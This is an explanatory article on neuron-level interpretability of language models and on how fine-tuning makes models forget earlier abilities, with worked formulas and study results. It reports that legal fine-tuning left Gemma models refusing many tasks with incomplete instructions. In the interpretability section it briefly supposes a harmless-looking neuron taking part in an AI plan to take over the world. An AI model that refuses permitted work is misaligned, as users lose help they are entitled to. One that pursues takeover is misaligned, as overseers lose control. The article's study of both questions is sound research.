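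The percentage also depends on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic, and more weakly to other voyages, steam engines and technologies of the time. A strict judge might count these as several jobs, while a lenient one might group them as one. When Cammarata considered only strong activations in small samples, he found that about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He cautions that this score is only a rough indication.

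In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. That figure is not comparable with the 90% because the project studied GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model, and scored whole neurons instead of poles. A neuron that responds to French text at one pole and to prices at the other would count as one polysemantic neuron, but as two poles with one job each. If 90% of poles have one job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have one job at each pole.

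Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison. Cammarata re-examined GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning, with a sampling error of about four percentage points either way. The model had not changed, so the entire rise from 1.7% in 2023 to 70% came from the tools and the standard of judgement. The 2023 figure was a poor guide to how readable the model was, but these numbers don't show how much of the rise came from better tools and how much from a looser standard.

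### Predicting a neuron from its description

A description of a neuron is more convincing if it lets someone predict the neuron's behaviour. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote, tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Most of the model's neurons are divided into groups called experts, and a component called a router chooses a few experts for each token.

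They first measured how much the weak activations matter. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero on each run raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. A description that covers only the strong activations may therefore still capture most of a neuron's effect, which makes the Titanic neuron's weak responses less of a problem.

Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier parts of the network drove each neuron and which later parts used its output. They grouped the cases where a neuron did similar work into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for "tornado". Some neurons had several important modes, but the number of modes was small.

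Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. The researchers tested these descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model used a description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- A model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these in place of the real ones recovered 73% of the performance that was lost when the neuron was switched off, as a share of the most that could be recovered.
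- A model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% comes from an easy comparison. Random text is rarely related to a neuron's subject, so even a description as broad as "American place names" might pick out the passages that activate a Colorado neuron. The explanation of the "don't stop" feature was also too broad, yet it scored well. The 73% is more informative because the simulation has to predict the activation strength at each token. But it still leaves more than a quarter of the recoverable effect unexplained, and it applies only to strong activations.

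Other studies reached less favourable conclusions about neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared the neurons of AlexNet, an older image network, with principal components, the directions in which the network's activations vary most. The principal components gave more complete explanations that were easier to understand. In language models, *Neurons Speak in Ranges* found that even the neurons most important for a concept were polysemantic. Different concepts tended to activate the same neuron at different strengths, with little overlap between the ranges.

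This last result is compatible with much of what Tigges and colleagues found. A neuron that responds strongly to one concept and moderately to another will seem to respond to only one if researchers look only at its strongest activations. This approach is reasonable if the moderate activations hardly affect the output, and Tigges and colleagues found that most of a neuron's influence comes from roughly the top and bottom 3% of its range. But an effect that is small on average could still matter for a rare and important behaviour.

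*NeuronScope* (2026) treats many neurons in three open models as polysemantic, meaning that each responds to more than one concept. It breaks each neuron's activity into several components and revises the explanation based on how the neuron responds. These explanations matched the neurons' activations better than those written in a single attempt. A short list of meanings therefore seems useful for describing neurons that don't fit a single label.

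### What a neuron adds to the output

Most descriptions of a neuron concern the inputs that activate it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what each neuron contributes to the model's output. Their Part 2, on safety applications, explains that an MLP neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the token's running list of numbers. Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian Lens to link these fixed lists to words, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

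One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds the word "John", because the program is called John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel is attributed to John. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, and an existing automated description of when it activates doesn't mention "John".

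Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, and that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Knowledge can therefore be spread across a network and still be partly interpretable.

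The 1% is a share of sampled cases, so it does not mean that 99% of neurons have a single meaning. The "John" neuron shows that the right description of a neuron depends on what the description is for. The neuron gives a researcher a clear answer to why the model wrote "John", but someone who used it to detect questions about password cracking would get false alarms from questions about the Bible.

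Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured how many neurons it takes to produce a particular behaviour. They chose subject-verb agreement, such as continuing "The parents" with "are" instead of "is", in Llama 3.1 8B. Their measure m is the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the wrong one. To test a proposed circuit, they fixed every neuron outside it at its average activation and computed:

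faithfulness = (m with only the circuit working − m with nothing working) / (m of the full model − m with nothing working)

Suppose the full model favours "are" by 4 points, the circuit alone favours it by 3.8, and a model with every neuron fixed has no preference. The circuit's faithfulness is then 0.95. A second measure, completeness, applies the same formula to the model with the circuit disabled. If that model still favours "are" by 0.2 points, the circuit's completeness score is 0.05. A perfect circuit would score 0 on this measure.

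Arora and colleagues came close to perfect scores on both measures with about 200 neurons, which is about as few units as a circuit of sparse-autoencoder features needs. Because neurons are the model's own parts, they also leave no reconstruction error of the kind that Engels and colleagues studied. In a second task, the model had to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small sets of neurons carried out individual steps, and altering them changed the answer.

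Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse partly because they measured the MLP's output, which mixes the contributions of all its neurons, and this made the circuits about 100 times larger. Arora and colleagues suggest that neurons work better because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. In the example with cats, cars and taxes, turning the directions by 30 degrees changed nothing because no such function acted on the two activations. In an MLP, the same turn would generally change the result, so training can favour lining concepts up with neurons. Subject-verb agreement is a simple behaviour, though, and more complicated ones may need far larger circuits.

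### Narrower neurons, but more of them

Cammarata also disputes that networks become harder to read as they grow. He trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. In a small version, one neuron might cover many kinds of car, while a larger version had separate neurons for specific kinds. He expects the neurons of larger language models to be easier to recognise for the same reason. But Zimmermann and colleagues found no such improvement in their tests with people.

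Even if each neuron becomes easier to label, a larger model uses more of them. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured this in 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. The study counted how many neurons a model has to keep active on each token for its prediction error to rise by no more than 2.9%, the same limit as in the Goodfire experiment. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose about twentyfold. The number also rose in the three other families of ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) models:

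| Model family | Weights, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

At one minute per neuron, a person would need more than two years of full-time work to examine all 286,000 neurons for a single token. That count covers everything the model needs for its predictions in general, and a specific behaviour may depend on far fewer neurons, as subject-verb agreement does. The count also doesn't measure whether each neuron has a single meaning. Larger models may well have clearer parts but still take more work to read.

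inneratom-ai also rechecked the Goodfire result. Tigges and colleagues had left one expert, which is active for every token, out of their cuts. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. When the recheck ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed only 12% to stay within the limit, so it is still sparse, if less so than the original figure suggests.

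The router may also make neurons look more specialised than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that much of the apparent selectivity came from how the router sorts tokens before the neurons receive them, but had not yet run this check on Goodfire's model.

### From labelled neurons to a whole network

Labeling every neuron correctly would not explain how a network reaches its answers. Two small networks could each have one neuron for "red" and one for "cylinder", with one network following Søgaard's decision tree for boxes and cylinders and the other always giving the opposite answer. Both networks would have the same neuron labels, so a researcher could not tell them apart without tracing how their later parts combine the two signals.

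Nanda worries mainly about such combinations. According to Hindustan Times, he thinks researchers may make sense of some of what a neuron does but will find it hard to guarantee a complete picture. In a deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks, so a neuron with a harmless label may still have a harmful role. Labelling the MLP neurons also leaves out the attention parts of a transformer.

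Cammarata replies that understanding accumulates as in a crossword, because each neuron that researchers understand limits the possible explanations of those connected to it. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he suggests that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about most, because a broad idea such as "deception" may cover many smaller mechanisms that nobody can identify in advance. So far this is mainly a research programme, and Cammarata calls it highly speculative that studying a network's own mechanisms might be most of what the field needs.

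The two sides agree more about single neurons than about whole networks. Nanda accepts that neurons can be partly understood, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some are polysemantic. But they disagree about how broad a description can be and still count as one meaning. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90% estimate. How much superposition occurs in language models is also unsettled, since an explanation of the cat-and-car neuron does not rule it out elsewhere.

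The 2026 results are strong enough to reject the older claim that single neurons are generally unreadable. But inference-opacity remains, because nobody can yet use a large model's labelled neurons to explain in general why it gives its answers.

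## How new training overwrites old knowledge

New training adjusts weights that a model already uses for other things, so it can change outputs unrelated to the new material. In a very simple model, the update rule gives the exact size of this change.

### How training on one item changes another

Take a neuron that outputs the weighted sum of its inputs, with no ReLU. It has already learned an item A, and a developer now trains it on a new item B. If training reduces half the squared error (the half only removes a factor of 2), each step changes every weight by the learning rate η, times the error on B, times B's input to that weight. The output for A then changes by:

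change for A = η × (target for B − output for B) × (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …)

The sum at the end is the overlap of the two inputs. If the overlap is zero, training on B leaves the output for A unchanged. Otherwise the change grows with the overlap and with the size of the error on B.

Suppose a neuron has two weights, both 0.5. Item A is (1, 1), and the neuron correctly outputs 1 for it. Item B is (1, 0), and the neuron outputs 0.5 when the correct answer is −1. The error is −1.5 and the overlap between the two items is 1, so one training step on B with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the output for A from 1 to 0.85. If the developer keeps training only on B until its error disappears, the first weight ends at −1 and the output for A at −0.5, although the correct answer for A is still 1.

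The neuron could have handled both items, since weights of −1 and 2 give the right answer to each. Training on A and B together would reach those weights. Training on B alone never changes the second weight, because B's second input is zero. The procedure also computes only the error on B, which shrinks from 1.5 to 0, so a developer watching that error sees steady improvement.

A large network is not linear, but much the same formula holds for small steps. The overlap is then calculated from slopes, which measure each weight's effect on the output, instead of from inputs. It is the sum, over all the weights, of the slope for A times the slope for B. Nobody can calculate it for everything a model has learned, because nobody has a full list of what that is.

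### The addition experiment

The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 how severe this interference can be. They trained a small network on 17 "ones" sums (1 + 1 to 9 + 1, and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9) until it answered all of them correctly, and then on 17 "twos" sums. According to a review by French (1999), *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, the share of ones sums it answered correctly fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten rounds and to zero after 15. At first, the network even got worse at 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which belong to both sets.

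People forget much more gradually. In a 1959 experiment, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. McCloskey and Cohen imitated this with a network. After the amount of new training at which people still recalled about half of the old pairs, the network produced almost none of them correctly. Roger Ratcliff found similar losses in 1990 in networks of several sizes and types.

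Both studies used a strict test, counting an item as forgotten if any of the network's outputs was more than 0.5 from its target. Later researchers found that such networks could often relearn the old items very quickly, so a score of zero did not always mean that the new training had erased them.

McCloskey and Cohen attributed the forgetting to shared weights, which also let a network generalise. A table with a separate row for each fact avoids the interference, but it cannot answer a question it does not contain. Researchers call this the stability-plasticity problem, because a system has to learn new material without losing the old. Many early remedies reduced the overlap between items by letting only a few neurons respond to each one. This reduced forgetting, but French notes that the networks became worse at handling new examples and at telling items apart.

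French also describes how, in subjects with a lot of regular structure, such as language, a network first trained on a random sample of the subject no longer forgot catastrophically. New examples resembled what it had already learned, so they required smaller changes. Today's language models start from a far larger sample of language and usually forget less than the addition network did, but they still forget a good deal.

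### Replaying old material

The most direct remedy is replay, in which developers mix old examples into the new training. If the developer replays A while training the neuron on B, the weights reach −1 and 2, and both answers are right.

But suppose the neuron had also learned a third item, C = (0, 1), with a correct answer of 0.5. Training on B alone would not have affected C, because the two have no overlap. When the developer replays A, however, the second weight rises from 0.5 to 2, and so does the output for C. Replay preserves the correct answer for A but makes the answer for C wrong, and the developer would discover this only by testing C.

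Replay also needs suitable old data. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that past data may be unavailable, as it usually is for a company that adapts somebody else's model. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, get around this by letting the model generate its own replay text. They then train on a combined loss:

loss = loss on new data + λ × KL(old model ‖ new model) on replayed text

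The KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities for the next token have moved from the old model's. It is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical, and λ sets how strongly training penalizes a change.

In one test, a model with 2 million weights learned to add, reverse, sort and add modulo 1,000, one task after another. It completely forgot each earlier task without replay, but retained them all when it also trained on examples it had generated itself. In another test, Marek and colleagues trained a version of Llama with 1 billion weights to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. The KL penalty almost eliminated the drop in its scores on three general-knowledge benchmarks, and worked equally well with self-generated text and with another model's pre-training data. When they used the other model's data as ordinary training text, without the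 KL penalty, Llama forgot more than it did with no replay. Replay can therefore increase forgetting if the "old" material is new to the model.

Even good replay text can miss rare facts, because it is only a sample. If a fact appears in one of every million texts a model generates, a sample of 100,000 texts has about a 10% chance of including it. The model may retain the fact anyway, because holding its outputs steady on related texts also limits changes to the weights the fact depends on. But the three benchmarks in the Verilog experiment cannot show whether the model retained such facts.

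The share of old data in the training set also affects how much a model forgets. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simplified case of supervised fine-tuning in which old and new behaviour compete for the same probability. If a fraction λ of the training data is old, the best-fitting model gives the old behaviour a probability of λ, so replaying 10% old data leaves the old behaviour with 10% of the probability. Real prompts often indicate which behaviour is appropriate, which reduces the competition.

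### Penalising changes to important weights

Developers can also leave the old data out and discourage changes to the weights that matter most for it. The best-known method is elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017. It adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

loss = loss on new task + (λ/2) × Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ\*)²

Here wᵢ\* is the value of weight i after the old task, and Fᵢ is the weight's importance, taken from the Fisher information. This is the average squared slope of the model's log-probabilities with respect to that weight, measured on the old task. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back toward its old value, and the spring is stiffer for more important weights.

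For item A, both of the neuron's weights have an importance of 1. With λ = 1, training on B stops when the first weight reaches −0.25, and the second stays at 0.5. The output for B is then −0.25 instead of −1, and the output for A is 0.25 instead of 1. The neuron has half learned B and half forgotten A, although weights of −1 and 2 would satisfy both. The penalty rules out those weights because it treats each weight separately, even when changes to two weights cancel out. Tracking pairs of weights would solve this, but a model with a billion weights has about half a billion billion pairs.

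The importance values also depend on the chosen sample. If the developer had computed them from C alone, the first weight would have had an importance of zero. Training on B would then have pushed it all the way to −1, and the model would have lost A, just as it would have without the penalty. The method also stores two extra numbers for every weight, its old value and its importance.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) provide some indirect evidence about this approach in *RL's Razor*. They trained a small image network in many ways and checked which measurements predicted how much it forgot. The change in the weights, adjusted for importance in the same way, accounted for only 58% of the variation in forgetting. Some large changes did no harm, and some small ones caused forgetting. None of these networks trained with the penalty, so the result does not show that the penalty fails, but it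 suggests that distance from the old weights is a rough guide to the loss of old abilities.

### Adding new weights

A third approach freezes the old weights and trains only new ones. The most popular version is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which adds the product of two thin tables to each large table of weights:

W′ = W + UV

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. If U has eight columns and V has eight rows, the addition holds 65,536 weights. Engineers can remove the addition at any time and recover the original model exactly.

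The protection lasts only while the addition is off. In the neuron, adding (−1.5, 0) to the frozen weights gives the right answer for B and the wrong one for A, just as ordinary training did. Switching the addition on for B and off for A would give the right answer for both, but somebody has to decide in advance which inputs belong to which group.

Experiments with LoRA give mixed results. Marek and colleagues found that LoRA learned less and forgot more than ordinary fine-tuning in a model with 205 million weights, but they used the same low learning rate for every method, which may not have suited LoRA. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) adapted several models to legal work and found that wider additions improved legal performance more but also caused more forgetting. They found the same trade-off when they averaged the weights of the original and adapted models, a technique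 called model merging.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The type of training also affects how much a model forgets. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of versions of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They trained some versions with supervised fine-tuning on example answers and others with reinforcement learning, which rewarded each correct answer. When the two methods reached the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning left scores on unrelated benchmarks nearly unchanged, while fine-tuning lowered them substantially. In mathematics, even small gains from fine-tuning came with a sharp drop in those scores.

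They explain the difference by how far training moves the model from its starting point. Many tasks have several good answers. Suppose a model gives 60% of its probability to one correct answer, 20% to another and 20% to a wrong one. Reinforcement learning works on answers the model produces, so it tends to raise both correct answers in proportion, to about 74% and 25%. Fine-tuning on examples that always use the second answer would push that answer towards 98% and leave 1% for each of the others. Both models would be right 99% of the time, but their KL divergences from the original, which measure how far their probabilities have moved, are about 0.43 and 2.74.

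This divergence, measured only on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small image network and 71% in the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues also constructed training labels that kept the image network's divergence as small as possible, and fine-tuning on them caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The choice of training answers therefore seems to matter more than the algorithm. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) supports this with the finding that example answers from a larger Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in Google's Gemma than in a smaller Qwen model, whose own answers were presumably closer to the examples.

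Other results don't fit so neatly:

- Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, compared which attention components mattered for chemistry questions before and after training. Reinforcement learning preserved about 68% of them and fine-tuning 52%, although the reinforcement-learning model had the larger KL divergence. They studied a single small model, and their reinforcement learning started from the fine-tuned version.
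- Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, tested a method in which a model learns from its own answers with itself as the teacher. It forgot more than a standard reinforcement-learning method and sometimes collapsed, so using the model's own answers is not enough to prevent forgetting.
- Thede and colleagues found average losses of about 13% after supervised fine-tuning, but under 3% after direct preference optimisation, which learns from fixed pairs of better and worse answers. This method does not use the model's own fresh answers either, though its formula does tie the model to its starting version.
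- *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that reinforcement learning forgot less in language models. In a simplified mathematical setting, however, fine-tuning could forget less if the original behaviour had only one peak of probability.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach made the most direct challenge in November 2026, in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. They argue that fine-tuning looked bad in many comparisons because researchers chose its settings for the new task alone. When they taught a Qwen model with 7 billion weights to use tools, the settings that scored best on that task caused catastrophic forgetting. A lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced the new-task score by about one percentage point but preserved nine more points on the old tasks.

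Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) proposed self-distillation fine-tuning in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. In this method, a copy of the model that can see an example answer guides the model's own attempts. Ordinary fine-tuning was competitive with it on science and tool use when the settings were chosen both for learning the new task and for keeping old abilities. On American bar exam questions, though, ordinary fine-tuning gained 23 points and lost 10 on old abilities, while self-distillation gained 27 and lost 5.

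This weakens the claim that supervised fine-tuning must cause forgetting, but *RL's Razor* also tested many settings and still found that reinforcement learning caused less. Together, the results suggest that supervised fine-tuning leaves less room for error. Developers can avoid most of the forgetting by choosing settings carefully, provided they measure old abilities as well as new ones.

Measuring the old abilities is hard to avoid, because Joshi and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the training itself and found none. Neither the distance the weights had moved nor the error on the new task showed which runs had caused catastrophic forgetting. The KL divergence might do better, but it gives one number for the whole model and does not identify what the model has lost. Choosing settings by their effect on old abilities has the same limit as replay, since it protects only the abilities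 that the developer tests. In these experiments, scores on most of the nine groups of old abilities rose and fell together, and testing three groups was enough to pick the same settings. Developers can therefore detect broad damage with fewer tests, but they could still miss a single lost fact.

### Whether larger models forget more

An early study of language models suggested that size makes forgetting worse. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, trained four sizes of the BLOOMZ model on five writing tasks in sequence, such as simplifying text and writing headlines. They then tested general knowledge with multiple-choice questions:

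| Weights | Score before | Score after | Average relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 27.2% | 23.8% | 9.5% |
| 1.7 billion | 28.7% | 24.5% | 10.7% |
| 3 billion | 30.0% | 24.3% | 14.6% |
| 7.1 billion | 33.1% | 25.6% | 18.4% |

The questions had four options, so guessing would score about 25%. All four models ended near that level, and the larger ones lost more mainly because they started with higher scores, as Luo and colleagues also suggest. On reasoning tests, the largest model fell from 59.2% to 49.2%, still above the smallest model's 47.4% before the new training. The study is therefore weak evidence that larger models retain less.

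Later work mostly suggests the opposite. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared models question by question and found that larger ones forgot somewhat less after instruction tuning and after extra pre-training on code or mathematics. But Thede and colleagues found no consistent effect of size in seven models with up to 80 billion weights.

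Marek and colleagues suggest that the results vary because models have different amounts of spare capacity after pre-training. A model can store only a limited amount, typically 2 to 4 bits per weight. They trained one small model on 20 tokens per weight and another on 17,000. With a KL penalty, the first learned Spanish without getting worse at English, while the second could improve at one language only at the expense of the other. Among models that were equally good at predicting text, the larger ones forgot less. These experiments used models with only a few million weights, but the finding could matter in practice because developers train some compact models on up to 60,000 tokens per weight to make them cheap to run.

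New training also seems to interfere less with what larger models have already learned. For *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) pre-trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion weights and inserted a rare artificial task into the data. In one experiment, 100 examples appeared together every 100 batches. Small models learned a little from each group of examples but lost it before the next group. Larger models kept part of what they learned and built on it.

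Huang and colleagues traced this to the overlap between the slopes. They measured it on a scale where 0 means two updates are at right angles and 1 means they point the same way. For neurons involved in the rare task, the overlap with updates from ordinary text averaged about 0.10 in a model with 20 million weights, though it varied widely from batch to batch. In a model with 1 billion weights, the average was almost exactly zero. According to their theory, a larger model can also learn the common material so well that little error remains. This helps because, under the interference formula, a small error causes only a small change elsewhere.

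This protection may not carry over to later updates. The rare task recurred during pre-training, but an update may never repeat it. The model also starts with large errors on new material, which cause larger changes to its weights. And because larger models learn more rare things, they have more of them to lose. When Joshi and colleagues repeated their experiments on a model with 14 billion weights, poorly chosen settings still caused catastrophic forgetting.

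### How developers update released models

Developers keep a released chatbot's weights fixed, so everyday use cannot overwrite what it learned in training. *Teaching AI to learn*, published in early 2026 by the publication Transformer, reported that a chatbot that appears to remember a user is looking up stored notes, and that chatbots often search the web to answer questions about recent events.

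According to Transformer, developers limit forgetting by mixing old material with new when they train a new checkpoint, and they use LoRA for smaller changes. Google lets business customers adapt its Gemini models this way, and Transformer says OpenAI and Anthropic probably use similar tools. Developers can also update a model through continual fine-tuning, which the article overlooks when it claims that they have to retrain a model on everything it has already learned.

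Ordinary post-training does less damage than many laboratory studies suggest. Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 pairs of models before and after various kinds of post-training. They mostly found low to moderate forgetting, with larger losses in cultural and general knowledge, and often clear gains in mathematics. Some of the losses were in following instructions. For example, when asked who was president of the United States, a model specialised for code might answer and then keep writing code, which made the answer hard to score.

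Forgetting in a commercial model happens before release, during the developer's training runs. A new checkpoint may have gone through several rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning since the previous one, and users get all the gains and losses at once.

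## Why losses after an update go unnoticed

Developers usually judge an update by comparing the average test scores of the old and new checkpoints. But a model can lose a lot while its average stays the same.

### How an average hides a loss

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. After an update, it gets 100 of those wrong, but it also gets 100 others right for the first time. Its score is 80% both times. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) writes the change in the score, in percentage points, as:

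change = 100 × (G − L) / N

Here N is the number of questions, G the number of correct answers gained and L the number lost. The two scores give only the difference between G and L. In this example, L could be anything from 0 to 200, because the new version gets 200 questions wrong and the old one may have answered all of them correctly. Even if the score had risen to 85%, the model could have lost up to 150 correct answers.

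*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on image recognition, calls each lost answer a negative flip and divides the number of flips by the total number of questions, which gives 10% here. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the number of questions the old version got right, which gives 12.5%. Both papers call the result the negative flip rate, so readers have to check the definition before comparing figures.

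Sheng and Lu found such flips in real updates of openly available models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal, while its successor, Qwen3, chose the howler monkey. Qwen3 also failed an arithmetic problem about a teacher's weekly income that Qwen2.5 had solved. The correct answer was $7,425, but Qwen3 gave $2,925, the result of counting one weekday instead of five. On one set of programming tasks, the new versions failed 17 to 40 of the 121 to 296 tasks that the old versions had solved.

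*MUSCLE* (2024) found more flips in updates that improved the overall score only slightly, so a stable average isn't a sign that there are few flips.

### Counting item by item

Harmon and colleagues therefore record the result for every question before and after post-training. Their sample-wise measures are:

forgetting F = (items right before and wrong after) / N

backward transfer BT = (items wrong before and right after) / N

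Lucky guesses distort both measures. A model that guesses on every yes-or-no question, both before and after an update, will appear to forget 25% of the answers, although it had learned none of them.

To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among k options. For every lucky guess there are then k − 1 unlucky ones, so the share of lucky guesses is the share of wrong answers divided by k − 1. A lucky guess looks like forgetting if the model gets the same item wrong after the update. If a_pre and a_post are the shares of correct answers before and after, the correction is:

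F_chance = (1 − a_pre) / (k − 1) × (1 − a_post)

F_true = F − F_chance, or zero if that is negative

Harmon and colleagues give the example of a four-option test on which accuracy drops from 80% to 70% and raw forgetting is 10%. Lucky guesses before the update make up 0.2 / 3, or 6.7%, of the items. Multiplying this by the 30% error rate after the update gives 2%, so the corrected forgetting is 8%. They report about 6%, which doesn't match their formula.

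In the example where the score stays at 80%, the correction for questions with four options is 1.3 percentage points, which leaves 8.7% of the items forgotten. With yes-or-no questions, the correction would be 4 points, leaving 6%.

The formula also assumes that guesses before and after the update are independent. A model that doesn't know an answer may well choose the same option both times. Fewer lucky guesses then turn into errors than the formula assumes, so the correction also subtracts some real forgetting.

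Answers can also flip without any update, because chatbots choose their words partly at random. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which repeated answers from the same version disagreed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. Testers can measure these random flips by running the old version twice on the same questions.

### What post-training removes

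For their comparison of nearly 30 pairs of models, Harmon and colleagues used 12 benchmarks that cover close to 100 subjects. The table gives the range of results for each kind of training, as corrected percentages of all items:

| Training | Forgotten | Gained |
|---|---|---|
| More pre-training on code or mathematics | 6.4% to 12.9% | 4.2% to 6.3% |
| Instruction tuning | 6.7% to 13.0% | 7.4% to 11.4% |
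| Reasoning training of a base model | 5.4% to 21.4% | 6.7% to 15.4% |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | 2.6% to 7.7% | 5.8% to 9.1% |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, much data | 1.3% to 28.8% | 1.4% to 9.7% |

After instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights lost 10.8% of the items and gained 11.4%. Its accuracy, corrected for luck, rose from 54.5% to 55.1%, so a developer who saw only the totals would conclude that almost nothing had changed. But the model lost 7.3% and gained 19.3% in mathematics, while it lost 25.3% and gained 3.9% in the group of tests that Harmon and colleagues call culture.

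The evidence for larger losses in culture across the other models is weak, because the culture group has only two tests, one on sports and one on film recommendations. The general-knowledge group is also mixed and includes tests of counting objects and understanding short stories.

Harmon and colleagues also reviewed ten earlier studies and rated the forgetting in most of them as high. They say their own results were milder because the artificial task sequences in continual-learning research differ from the way developers post-train models.

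Some of the worst results are partly due to the format of the answers. Two models trained heavily on code lost 14.9% and 17.7% of the items, but they sometimes replied with a number when the test required an option's letter. A change from right to wrong is therefore evidence that the model no longer gives the right answer in the required form, but it may still have the knowledge.

### Lost abilities and habits

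Users also rely on abilities and habits that factual tests don't cover. With CapTrack, Thede and colleagues extend the term "forgetting" to any systematic change that makes a model less capable, helpful or reliable. They use 28 benchmarks to measure what a model can do when prompted well, what it does by default, and how reliably it carries out instructions.

After post-training on legal data, a Qwen model with 80 billion weights performed 16.4% worse in other languages, and its answers became 4.3% less detailed. These losses did not show up on a demanding knowledge test, where its score rose by 0.4%, or on a test of following instructions, where its score rose by 0.7%.

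Supervised fine-tuning on legal data caused much larger changes in other models:

- Llama models lost 29.4% of their multilingual performance and 16.6% on conversations with several turns.
- Gemma models became 54.9% less willing to attempt tasks with incomplete instructions, and often refused them.
- Answers became 39.3% less detailed in Gemma and 35.8% less in Llama, but only 3.4% less in Qwen.

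Direct preference optimisation after fine-tuning reversed some of the damage. For example, the fine-tuned Llama models' answers covered 14.1% less of the relevant information than the original models' answers before this step, and 4.8% more after it. But when Thede and colleagues applied the method directly to the original models, it also made Llama 7.1% worse at refusing unsafe requests.

Whether such a change is a loss depends on the user. A lawyer may prefer shorter answers, and Thede and colleagues accept that some changes are trade-offs. CapTrack also compares averages for each ability, so gains on some items can still offset losses on others. Fewer losses go unnoticed this way, but a developer would also have to count changes item by item to find flips within each ability.

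Commercial models also lose behaviors between versions. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) compared several versions of Claude on a small set of coding tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the task required Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data. Either change could break a company's software even if the solution were correct.

### The missing inventory

All these comparisons start from questions that somebody has asked the old version. If the new version wrongly answers a question that nobody asked the old one, the error could be a loss or a gap that was always there. Finding every loss would require a list of everything the old version could answer correctly, and no such list exists.

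The training data can't serve as the list of what a model knows, because the model doesn't learn everything in it and also generalises beyond it. Nobody can read the list off the weights either. Asking the model to write down what it knows would produce only a sample, and some of the entries would be false.

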